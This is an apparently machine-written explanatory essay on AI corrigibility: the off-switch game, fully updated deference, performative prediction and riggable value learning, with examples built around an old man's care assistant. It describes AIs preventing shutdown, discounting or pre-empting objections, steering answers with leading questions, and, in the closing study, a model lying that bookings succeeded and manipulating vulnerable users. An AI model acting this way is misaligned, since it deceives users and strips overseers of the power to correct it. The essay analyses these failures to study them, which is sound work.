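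The example has three candidate utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, which are rules for scoring outcomes. The AI gives each a one-third chance of being the right one, and no outcome scores well on all three. It assumes that people act in ways that score fairly well on the right one. When it begins to pursue U₁, it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button and infers that U₁ is wrong. That leaves U₂ and U₃ with a 50% chance each.

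To work out what the AI should do next, suppose the ideal outcome for each function scores 100 on that function and 0 on the other two. The best compromise between U₂ and U₃ scores 55 on both, and people left alone would reach 70 on whichever of the two is right.

| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Carry on with U₁ | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 50 |
| Pursue the best compromise | 55 |
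| Shut down and leave it to people | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, then pursue it | Nearly 100 |

Among the first five options, shutting down is best. More generally, it beats the compromise whenever

½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃)

where c is the compromise outcome, and h₂ and h₃ are what people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were right. The AI may therefore defer even if people are much worse than it is at getting things done, because they will at least pursue the right goal. A wider range of candidates usually strengthens the case for deferring, since a compromise between many different goals tends to serve each of them badly. But if U₂ rewards paperclips and U₃ rewards staples, a universe filled with half of each may do better than anything people would plausibly do, and the AI will not defer.

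The sixth option undoes all this by letting the AI prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then do better than they would. An AI that foresees this while still uncertain has a reason to stop anyone from reaching the button today.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the problem as a story about an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off, because they know the colour and it does not. It asks them the colour, they say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about what people wanted, but only about the colour.

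Arbital argues that giving the AI uncertainty that no evidence can resolve also fails. If nothing people do reveals which utility function is right, the AI has no reason to think they will pursue the right one, and so no reason to defer to them. It will weight each candidate function by its probability and maximise the total, as if its designers had given it that total as a fixed goal.

### What divides the two sides

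Some alignment researchers think this is a weak argument against moral uncertainty, their term for giving an AI a range of possible utility functions. They point out that the AI in the example does harm only if none of its three candidates is right. If one is right, an AI that avoids shutdown, identifies that candidate and pursues it will give people more of what they want than they would get by switching the AI off. If none is right, the designers chose a bad prior (the probabilities the AI starts with), and that mistake could ruin almost any approach to alignment.

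A commenter in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* also does not find the problem very compelling, but accepts that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is still something to learn.

Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, makes a similar case in an exchange with Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten. In his view, the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. If the prior merely left out the exact truth but included something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value. He also asks what is wrong with an AI that wants to keep observing. Nobody needs to stop it if its observing is guaranteed to be harmless, and if observing might do harm, the AI cannot be sure people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask.

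Yudkowsky answers that the AI can act without becoming certain. It stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. For any learning rule anyone can currently write down, he expects that average to be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. The AI would also resist repairs to the rule, just as it would resist changes to a fixed goal.

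According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. That depends on two further assumptions: that designers can write a prior that includes something close to people's real values, and that getting close is nearly as good as getting them exactly right. Russell's side expects both to hold. Yudkowsky rejects the first, and his view of what a wrong average would do gives little reason to rely on the second.

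The sides also disagree about what an off switch is for. If it is there to help the AI learn, it can fall out of use once the AI has learned enough, but if it is there to protect people from the designers' mistakes, it has to work when the prior is wrong. The reply sets that case aside as a separate problem, which makes it less reassuring than it first appears. But real systems may take a long time to approach the limit of full updating, and an AI that is unsure what people want could be safer until then. People who find Yudkowsky's objection convincing have a reason to pursue corrigibility as a separate aim instead of hoping that it will follow from uncertainty.

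### An AI that is sure of the wrong thing

The objection matters less if bad models are unlikely. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies what happens when one occurs anyway. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) covers what researchers now often call assistance games, in which an AI tries to maximise a person's utility function without being told what that function is.

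In one of his games, a plan is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, while a safe alternative is worth 1 to everyone. The AI does not know which kind of person it is serving, but the person knows and can advise it. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the AI value the plan at 54 instead of −50 for the second group. An AI with this error will choose the plan whatever the person says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1.

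The error does damage only when the AI is faulty and the person is one of those the plan hurts. This happens 5% of the time, but the loss is 50 each time, so the average loss is 2.5. Even if she always gives the best possible advice, the average payoff is about −1. A shutdown command does not help, because the AI judges it by the same faulty values and ignores it. If the programmers hard-wire the AI to obey the command, she can get an average of 0.9, as long as the AI has no way to avoid the switch.

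Carey explains that the earlier theorems assume the AI's beliefs about the person's values are correct given the evidence. If the reward function is wrong, more evidence does not bring those beliefs closer to the truth.

An AI could check its model by testing how well it predicts people. Milli and colleagues proposed a robot that obeys every order for a trial period and compares the orders with its own predictions. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently. Carey gives a counterexample in which the AI's categories are too coarse. A person keeps choosing the better of two actions, but the AI records both as the same action. It predicts her choices perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the worse one. Similarly, the old man might always choose the carer he knows, while the assistant records only "carer booked". It would predict his choices perfectly but could still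 send a stranger every night.

An AI can also get the model wrong in less obvious ways. To infer a man's values from his choices, it has to make assumptions about what his actions lead to and how much he cares about the future. If he refuses a carer in March, he may care little about falling in September, or he may care a great deal but expect not to fall. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that nearly all standard models of behaviour are sensitive to errors in these two assumptions. The result concerns whether the AI learns exactly the right ranking of possible courses of action. If its assumptions are only slightly wrong, the ranking it learns will presumably be close to the right one.

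The simulator trap is most worrying when the assistant's model of a person lets it explain away his protests. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the man would be better off with a night carer. It also expects him to be too proud to admit this, so it puts the chance that he refuses at 90% if the carer would be good for him and 100% if she would not. When he refuses, Bayes' rule lowers the assistant's confidence only from 99% to 98.9%. His objection makes almost no difference, even though the assistant has listened to him and updated correctly. Refusing again more loudly won't help him, because if pride explains the first refusal, it will also explain the second.

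### When a protest should come as a surprise

Defenders of moral uncertainty answer that a good reasoner should notice when something happens that all its hypotheses made very unlikely, and should then suspect that the right hypothesis is missing. Surprise is commonly measured as −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability of the event, so 30 bits correspond to odds of about one in a billion. An AI that sees something this unlikely should look for a new explanation before it accepts the event as a coincidence.

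Nearly all the evidence gathered for Newton's mechanics over the centuries also fit relativity, because it came from situations where the two theories make almost the same predictions. Similarly, everything the assistant has seen the old man do may fit both a proud man who secretly wants a carer and a man who fears carers because one stole from his late wife. If he changes the locks and sleeps in a chair against the front door, pride is no longer a good explanation. An assistant that had never considered theft should then start looking for an explanation like it.

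Some defenders go further and say that the objection from fully updated deference sets an impossible standard, because no rational agent could keep deferring to people forever, whatever it learned about their reliability. On this view, an AI that stays open to well-founded corrections is as corrigible as anyone can reasonably ask.

The answer works for an AI that can come up with new hypotheses. Many learning systems can only shift probability among the hypotheses their designers supplied, and can't add another however badly those predict the data. Carey's faulty AI has just one reward function and no way to question it.

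Accurate prediction also makes surprises rarer. If the simulator gave the man's refusal a 95% chance, the refusal carries less than a tenth of a bit of information and gives no reason to suspect a missing hypothesis. A simulator can predict his refusal without any information about the theft behind it, because a proud man and a frightened one say "No" equally often. The defence is therefore weaker against a simulator that predicts his behaviour correctly for the wrong reasons than against one that predicts it incorrectly.

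### Knowing his answer and knowing what is good for him

In the off-switch game, a rational person's answer reveals whether the plan is good for her, so an AI that can predict the answer with certainty also knows whether the plan is good for her. With real people, an AI can be certain of the answer and still be unsure whether the plan is good for them.

Suppose the assistant is certain that the man will refuse the night carer, and puts the chance that she would be good for him at 60%. Asking him and doing as he says has a value of 0, because no carer comes. Hiring her without asking has an expected value of 2. So the assistant hires her, although by its own estimate there is a 40% chance that this is a mistake. Its uncertainty about his good gives it no reason to consult him, because an answer it can already predict with certainty gives it no new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues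 note in passing that a completely predictable person reduces the robot's incentive to leave its off switch alone. If the designers had made the man's answer the target, the assistant would respect his refusal, even when he would have been glad of the carer.

Conversely, the assistant may have no idea whether he will say yes but still be sure that the carer is good for him. It then has nothing to learn by asking, and asking is risky if he might wrongly refuse.

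Even an AI that knows a person's values perfectly may not know a fact that the person knows, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote. The old man may have arranged for his neighbour's grandson to sleep in the spare room from April, and not yet told the assistant. A simulator built on what the assistant knows would be right about how he weighs his safety against his savings, but it would predict that he will accept a carer. If the assistant asked him anyway, he would mention the grandson.

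## What becomes of an objection that was predicted

If the assistant hires a night carer without asking, the old man can still object when she arrives. According to the third step of the argument, his objection may change nothing, because the assistant has already predicted it. Whether that follows depends on what the assistant does with the objections it predicts.

### Complying early, discounting and preventing

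Suppose the assistant is considering a carer and is almost certain that the man would object to her on the first evening. It has at least three options:

- It can comply early, by dropping the plan before he says anything.
- It can discount the objection as a mistake. It hires the carer, listens to his complaint and keeps her on, because it decided beforehand that he would only be complaining out of pride.
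- It can prevent the objection. For instance, it could book a carer who arrives after he has fallen asleep and leaves before he wakes, so that he never learns about her.

The prediction is the same in each case, and equally accurate. What differs is how much he can change by speaking.

| Treatment | What happens in March | What he can change by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Complying early | No carer comes | If he says he wants one, the assistant hires her |
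| Discounting | The carer comes and he complains | Nothing, because she keeps coming |
| Preventing | The carer comes without his knowledge | Nothing, because he doesn't know there is anything to object to |

The person loses his power to correct the assistant only if it discounts his objection or prevents it, and both require more than a prediction. To discount his objection, the assistant needs a rule that gives his objections little weight. To prevent it, the assistant has to arrange his circumstances so that he doesn't object. If designers put the same simulator into an assistant that drops any plan he objects to, he would have as much control as if it could predict nothing. So the ability to predict objections does not by itself make an AI uncorrectable, although accurate predictions do make objections easier to prevent.

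Complying early also risks dropping plans he would have accepted. If the assistant's predictions of refusal are right 95% of the time, he would have accepted one in twenty of the plans it drops. He won't complain about these because he never hears of them. The assistant could fix this by telling him that it considered a night carer and dropped the idea because it expected him to refuse. Without such notice, he keeps the power to correct the assistant but often lacks the information to use it.

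Discounting an objection is sometimes right. A nurse does not take out a drip every time a delirious patient demands it. But the nurse answers to a doctor, to the family and to the patient once he recovers, and any of them can overrule her. An assistant that discounts the old man's objections also needs someone who can overrule it, or nobody will catch the cases where he was right.

An assistant can also believe that a person's objection to a carer is mistaken and still send the carer home because the person objected. An AI that defers only to learn has no reason to do this once it has learned all it can, so designers would have to add a separate rule requiring it.

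An outsider could not tell by counting complaints whether an assistant drops every plan its user would object to or hides those plans from the user, because the user never complains in either case. The outsider would have to see the plans themselves, including the ones the assistant dropped.

### A committee that need not meet

The same issue arises when a group of people oversees an AI. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues draw on work at Google DeepMind to discuss "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, even those that surpass human abilities. An AI might point out flaws in an output before a person rates it, or people and AI might rate outputs separately and then combine their ratings.

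There is some evidence that this works for checking facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI ratings according to how confident the AI was, and did better than with either alone. Giving people an AI assistant also made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence.

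The team goes further on values, arguing that people must stay involved in training, evaluating and monitoring AI systems because human values keep changing and people are by definition the source of information about them. An AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them.

A commenter on their post disagreed, partly because people's answers depend so much on context. The commenter added that AI systems will become able to predict how people behave in situations that have never come up, so nobody should rely on an AI's ignorance of human behaviour to keep it corrigible. In the commenter's view, a committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting such systems can work out what the committee would say about a given proposal at a given time and use that as its feedback. If the prediction is accurate,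 the committee doesn't need to meet. Meeting may even be harmful, because a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only inside the AI's decision procedure.

The team asked in reply how anyone would know the predictions were accurate, since checking them requires some human input. If the AI passes, people can provide less input, but they should keep monitoring it because values change and systems drift. An AI that predicts people's values perfectly might also deceive them, for example by behaving well in training and differently once in use. The team added that its argument was mainly about training, evaluation and monitoring, and less about decisions an AI makes in the moment.

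The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the commenter's claim begins with "if the prediction is accurate" and the team asks how to establish that. If the AI is wrong about 1% of proposals, a real committee would still agree with it 300 times in a row about 5% of the time. Being fairly confident that the error rate is below 1% would therefore take roughly 300 meetings without a mismatch. The result would hold only if later proposals resemble those in the test and the AI behaves the same way when nobody is checking.

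The commenter is right that ignorance is a poor basis for corrigibility, but the point about manipulation is weaker. Although nobody can bribe or threaten a simulated committee, the AI still writes the proposals. If a slanted proposal would persuade the real members, an accurate simulation of them will also approve it, with no person present to notice the slant.

The exchange also confuses the information a committee provides about what its members think with its power to make decisions that take effect, such as a vote that stops a project. An accurate prediction can supply the information, but a predicted vote stops the project only if the AI chooses to act on it. If it doesn't, the real members need to be able to meet, find out what the AI is doing and stop it. They can keep that power even if they seldom meet, so accurate prediction is a reason to hold fewer meetings but not to abolish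 the committee.

### Telling him what he will do

So far the assistant has kept its predictions to itself. Suppose instead that at noon it has to write its prediction, "accept" or "refuse", on a card and show it to the old man, who decides at six whether to let the carer in. He is tired of being predictable and is determined to do the opposite of what the assistant predicts.

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, set it out in a few lines. Let P be the prediction and A the action. The predictor's task is to make P = A. If the person sees the prediction and always defies it, then A = not-P. Putting the two together gives

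P = not-P

which has no solution. If the card says "refuse", he accepts, and if it says "accept", he refuses.

A better simulator does not help. Suppose the assistant writes "refuse" whenever it can find no correct answer. It can then predict that he will accept, as can anyone else who knows the rule. His daughter could write "accept" in a sealed envelope and be right, and the assistant could do the same in a private note. But it can't put the correct answer on the card, because showing him the card changes what he does. Calculating faster than he can doesn't help either. The assistant could wait until just before six, when he no longer has time to react, but by then it is hardly making a prediction.

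The philosopher Michael Scriven drew a larger conclusion in his 1965 paper, *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. In his version, the person has the same information and ability as the predictor, works out the prediction without being told it, and then defies it. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, note that the argument does not depend on randomness in physics or on any limit to the predictor's data or computing power.

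Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven went too far. A simple machine that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, also contradicts any prediction it is given, yet an outside observer can easily predict its output. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. The dispute matters little for the old man, because he cannot run the simulator himself and has no prediction to defy unless the assistant shows it to him or he finds it out.

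Few people defy every prediction. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the predictions they hear about. Someone who learns that others expect him to help a neighbour mend a shed may well help, and he is no less free for doing so. But he may have reason to defy a prediction if he learns that the predictor is using it to manipulate him. If the old man discovers that the assistant hired the carer because it expected him to grumble for a week and then give in, he has a new reason to hold out.

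Telling him the prediction therefore lets him prove it wrong, but that is less than the power to correct the assistant. If the assistant discounts his objections, he can prove its card wrong every day and the carer will still come. And if it knows that he always does the opposite of what the card says, it can get him to accept her by writing "refuse", so it can choose what he does even though every prediction it shows him turns out wrong.

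### Forecasts that have to survive their own announcement

Economists met the same problem with public forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so undermine itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for this effect when predicting prices, and Herbert Simon showed the same for elections. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a simple version of their result in *Performative Prediction*.

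Let p be the announced chance of some event, and f(p) the chance of the event once people have heard the announcement. A correct announcement needs

p = f(p)

Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point. If f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never makes the response jump, there is at least one. The graph of f is then an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right, and any such line must touch the square's diagonal, which marks the points where the forecast equals the outcome.

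Suppose a carer calls every evening, and each afternoon the assistant tells the man the chance that he will let her in. He is mildly contrary, so that

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

If the assistant announces a 0% chance that he will let her in, he does so on 80% of evenings, and if it announces 100%, he does so on 30%. If the rate falls linearly in between, an announcement of p is correct only when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which makes p about 53%.

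Suppose also that he would let her in on 70% of evenings if he heard no forecast. A private forecast of 70% would be right, but if the assistant announces 70%, the true figure falls to 45%. If it then announces 45%, the figure rises to 57.5%, and the next rounds give about 51% and 54%. Each error is half the size of the last, so the forecasts settle at 53%. That forecast is correct, but it changes his behaviour, because he turns the carer away on 47% of evenings instead of the 30% he would have if the assistant had kept quiet.

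The defiant man has no fixed point because his response jumps. Suppose he lets the carer in whenever the announced chance is below 50% and refuses otherwise. Then f(p) is 1 below 50% and 0 from there on, so its graph never meets the diagonal, where the announced chance would equal the actual one. The same problem can arise without a stubborn person. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

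Other responses allow several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers who see a high figure withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. The response curve is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

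so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come out exactly right. The 60% forecast is unstable. If the AI starts slightly above or below it and keeps adjusting to what readers do, it moves further away each time. The other two are stable, and which of them the AI publishes largely decides whether the bank survives.

Developers might hope to keep such an AI honest by rewarding it for accuracy. A common method penalises the squared gap between the forecast and what happens, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. For this bank, the average penalties are:

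| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An AI gets the lowest penalty by announcing that a bank run is certain. The announcement overstates the danger, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict, and the second effect outweighs the first. This scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, provided the forecast's influence is limited. No scoring rule can guarantee this for questions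 with more than two possible outcomes.

Honest forecasting would not be enough for the old man either. Suppose the same curve gives the chance that he will still be living at home at Christmas. If the assistant tells him 90%, he keeps up his exercises and probably stays, but if it tells him 10%, he loses heart and probably moves to a care home. Both forecasts are honest and have the same average penalty, so an assistant that aims only for accuracy has no reason to choose the one he would prefer.

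### When predictions shape their own data

Machine-learning researchers study such effects as "performative prediction", a framework introduced in the paper *Performative Prediction* (2020). A performative prediction is one that influences what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, and drivers switch to it and fill it.

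Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model on the latest results. Retraining settled the old man's forecasts at 53% because each extra point in the forecast moved his behaviour by only half a point. If it moved him by a full point, so that f(p) = 1 − p, the assistant would announce 70%, then 30%, then 70% again, and never reach the correct figure of 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general theorem that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

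When retraining does settle, the resulting model fits the data it has helped to produce at least as well as any other model would. Researchers call such a model performatively stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data challenges it. A different model might still do better on the data that it would produce. According to a recent review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), repeated retraining can fail by never settling, or by settling on a model that is worse than necessary and possibly unfair.

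In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may choose among forecasts at random can always find ones that are right on average, however people respond, even if a small change in the forecast reverses their response. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin each day to decide whether to tell the defiant man that he has a 49% or a 50% chance of accepting the carer. He accepts her whenever he hears 49% and refuses whenever he hears 50%. Over a year he accepts her about half the time, which is close to the average forecast. Any check that groups the two figures together finds no error, although every forecast was about 50 points out.

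Perdomo also shows that such accuracy can be of little use, because a forecast can pass every test of calibration, meaning that events happen as often as predicted, while explaining none of the variation in what happens. Suppose a fatalist does the opposite of the defiant man and goes along with whatever he hears, so that f(p) = p. If the assistant always tells him 50%, he lets the carer in on half of all evenings. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help predict which evenings those will be. If the assistant always told him 100%, he would let her in every time and the forecast would never be wrong.

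A good record of predictions is therefore weak evidence about where a person's answers came from. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a model can predict well either by learning what people already do or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. It can steer people who never hear the prediction, as with the video site's visitors. If the assistant predicts that the old man will come to like having a night carer, and hires her for that reason, he may well say in September that he wouldn't be without her. The prediction would then be correct, but he might never have given that answer if the assistant hadn't hired her in March.

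## How the AI's choice of questions changes the answers

A simulator that predicts the old man's answer in every context also shows which context will produce a given answer. If the assistant wants him to agree to a night carer, it can wait to ask until his worried daughter visits, when the simulator predicts he will say yes. It doesn't have to lie to him, and it can accurately record the answer he gave.

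An AI that is still learning its values already has some, and it may use those to steer what it learns next. Armstrong called this motivated value selection. The AI could put certain questions to certain people, ask when they are tired, or use words that they understand differently. It could also exploit cases that are similar but draw different reactions. In the trolley problem, for example, people react differently to pulling a lever that sends a train into someone than to pushing someone in front of it. If designers expect the AI to generalise from simple cases, it can present whichever case leads to the rule it prefers. In the extreme, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel through which they respond and answer its own questions.

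### Cake or death

An AI has a reason to prefer one answer if some goals are easier to achieve than others. In Armstrong's example, an agent does not know whether it should bake people cakes or kill them, and it gives each goal a 50% chance of being right. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it scores one point for each cake or death if that goal is right. It can also ask before acting, and it will adopt whichever goal it is told is right.

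If the agent doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, each worth half a point, for a total of 1.5. If it asks, it will either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and will fully approve of whichever it does. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2, so the agent should ask. But an agent can get this sum wrong by judging its future actions by its present, undecided values. A cake then counts for only half a point even after someone has told the agent that cake is right. Asking appears to be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5, or 1, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem, and notes that designers can easily make the mistake without realising it.

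The sophisticated version does not make this mistake. The agent judges its future actions by its future values, but it predicts that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because it will then certainly bake one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question and kills three people. Predicting the answer does not change its goal, because only an answer that somebody actually gives can do that. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would give up some of its score to get the answer.

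An accurate simulator therefore gives an AI a second reason not to ask. In the off-switch game, the AI skips a question because it already has the answer and will act on it. Here the AI would have asked if it couldn't predict the answer, but it can, so it skips the question to avoid having to act on the answer.

### A leading question

The old man's assistant can usually do better than staying silent, because it can choose the wording. Suppose it adopts whatever he says about a night carer as its goal. If he says yes, it can easily book one and scores 10. If he says no, it has to keep him safe at night by other means, which is harder, and it scores 4. A neutral question gets a yes with probability 0.3. A leading one, which mentions how badly his daughter has slept since his fall, gets a yes with probability 0.8. The expected scores are:

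Neutral: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

Leading: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

So the assistant asks the leading question. The three extra points come from making the easier goal 50 percentage points more likely, when that goal scores 6 points more, and not from looking after him better. If both goals scored the same, the assistant would have no reason to prefer either wording.

A Bayesian will object that no competent learner could gain anything this way. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the man really wants a carer, and that he answers the neutral question truthfully. He always says yes to the leading question if he wants a carer, but he often says yes when he doesn't, so the overall chance of a yes is 80%. A learner that accounts for this will discount his yes. After a yes, it puts the chance that he wants a carer at 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, and after a no it puts it at zero. Weighted by the chance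 of each answer, its average estimate is 0.8 × 37.5%, or 30%, the same as before it asked.

Whatever the question, a Bayesian learner's belief after hearing the answer must, on average, equal its belief beforehand, a rule known as conservation of expected evidence. The leading question cannot push the learner in a chosen direction, and it provides less information than the neutral one.

Defenders of this view apply it to more alarming questions, such as whether people would like an AI to lobotomise them and drug them into permanent pleasure. If the AI thinks this very unlikely, the question isn't worth asking. If it is seriously unsure, people should want it to ask. If it is confident that the answer is yes, its beliefs are badly wrong, and that is a bigger problem than its choice of questions. On this view, the task is to keep the AI's beliefs about people accurate.

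Armstrong replied that the argument works only if the answer counts as evidence about something else. If the AI's instructions are to do whatever the man agrees to, his yes defines the target, so there is no separate fact for the AI to get wrong. *Learning and manipulating learning*, his introduction to a later paper on the subject, gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped and left on a rock. You can visit the coin in an hour, and you want to know whether it will show heads in two hours. You start at 50% and update on what you see at the visit, which looks like ordinary learning, except that you are also allowed to turn the coin over while you are there.

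Both sides are right about different designs, so it matters which design people use. A standard reward model is closer to the one Armstrong worries about, because the usual formula doesn't distinguish deserved approval from approval gained through flattery.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give exact definitions. A reward function, R, is a rule for scoring what happens. A learning process takes a history, h, of everything the AI has done and observed, and gives each reward function a probability. The AI's policy, π, is its plan for choosing actions, including which questions to ask. The expected learned reward function is

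Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

The learning process is unriggable if this is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the history. The assistant's process is riggable because the weight on "book a carer" is 0.3 if the assistant asks the neutral question and 0.8 if it asks the leading one.

A stronger condition is that the AI's actions only reveal facts that do not depend on them. Let μ be the environment, meaning everything about the world that determines what the AI will observe in response to each action. The process is uninfluenceable if μ alone settles how likely each reward function is, and the history matters only as evidence about μ:

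P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. Success is easier in banking in this example, so banking scores 10 and medicine scores 1.

| What the child believes about the parents | Kind of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Uninfluenceable | None |
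| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not its odds |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the child's goal |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. By conservation of expected evidence, the AI's beliefs about the environment must average out to its initial beliefs, whatever it does. Each possible environment gives fixed probabilities to the reward functions, so the AI's beliefs about the reward functions must also average out to their initial values, whatever policy it follows.

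The reverse does not always hold, as the table's second row shows. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking her makes banking the child's goal, and asking him makes it medicine, so no fact about the parents settles the goal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function, provided it can draw on a large enough set of possible environments. The goals this substitute process sets can look strange. If both parents would say "banker", it sets a goal of one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's.

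An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a chess game. On heads, the agent plays white and scores a point if white wins. On tails, it plays black and scores if black wins. Before the toss, it may swap the two rewards without swapping sides. Each reward is still 50% likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps, because it then scores by losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong had already noticed this kind of loophole in 2015. His stricter rule closes it by requiring the odds of each reward to stay the same given any fact, such as which side the agent is playing.

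Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the child in the third row loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be the goal. Asking her is then worse by both the banker's and the doctor's standards, but the child still asks her because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a version of this problem in a small grid. One agent learned to ask neither parent, though both would have told it to become a doctor. Without an answer, its reward function still gave half its weight to banking, so it pursued the banking reward immediately. It scored 4.9 by that function but −0.1 as a doctor.

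### What he would have said

The paper also offers a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable, which is to define the AI's goal by what would have happened if nobody had switched the AI on. If the goal is whatever someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago, the AI cannot change it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own. If the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained by then if nobody had switched the AI on, the AI can still put its own note inside, but that neither changes the goal nor helps the AI learn it.

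To do this in general, designers choose a default policy, π₀, and define the target by what the AI would have learned if it had followed that policy:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h)

For the old man, the default might be to ask the neutral question on a quiet morning when he is alone. If his daughter is visiting when the assistant raises the subject, the target is still the answer he would have given on the quiet morning. The chance that this answer is yes stays at 30%, and the assistant can expect no more than 5.8 however it words its question. The leading question is now just a worse way to find out what he would have said. A good simulator is useful here because it can estimate his answer under the default conditions even if nobody asked him under those conditions. In the grid experiment, the agent with a counterfactual target went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and scored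 0.9.

The remedy has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the default, and people's answers can disagree even when nobody is manipulating them. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. If the default is one conversation in March, the target doesn't change when the man changes his mind in September.

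The remedy also doesn't protect people from an AI whose goal is badly chosen. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a process that always settles on the same reward function, which counts how often the human teacher smiles. Nothing the AI does can change that goal, so the process passes both tests. The AI still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile. Similarly, if the assistant's fixed goal is for the man to say he is content, it has a strong incentive to influence what he says.

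### Models trained to win approval

Even when no one intends it, language models can learn to influence the people who rate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from users played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The users' requests included emotional support and help booking a trip.

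When the booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had another model filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. The lying stopped, but the model began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is close to rigging, because the model encouraged users to want something else when it couldn't give them what they wanted.

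In the emotional-support conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, and it encouraged them in habits such as drug use while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity hardly showed the change, so a developer who relied on them could easily have missed it.

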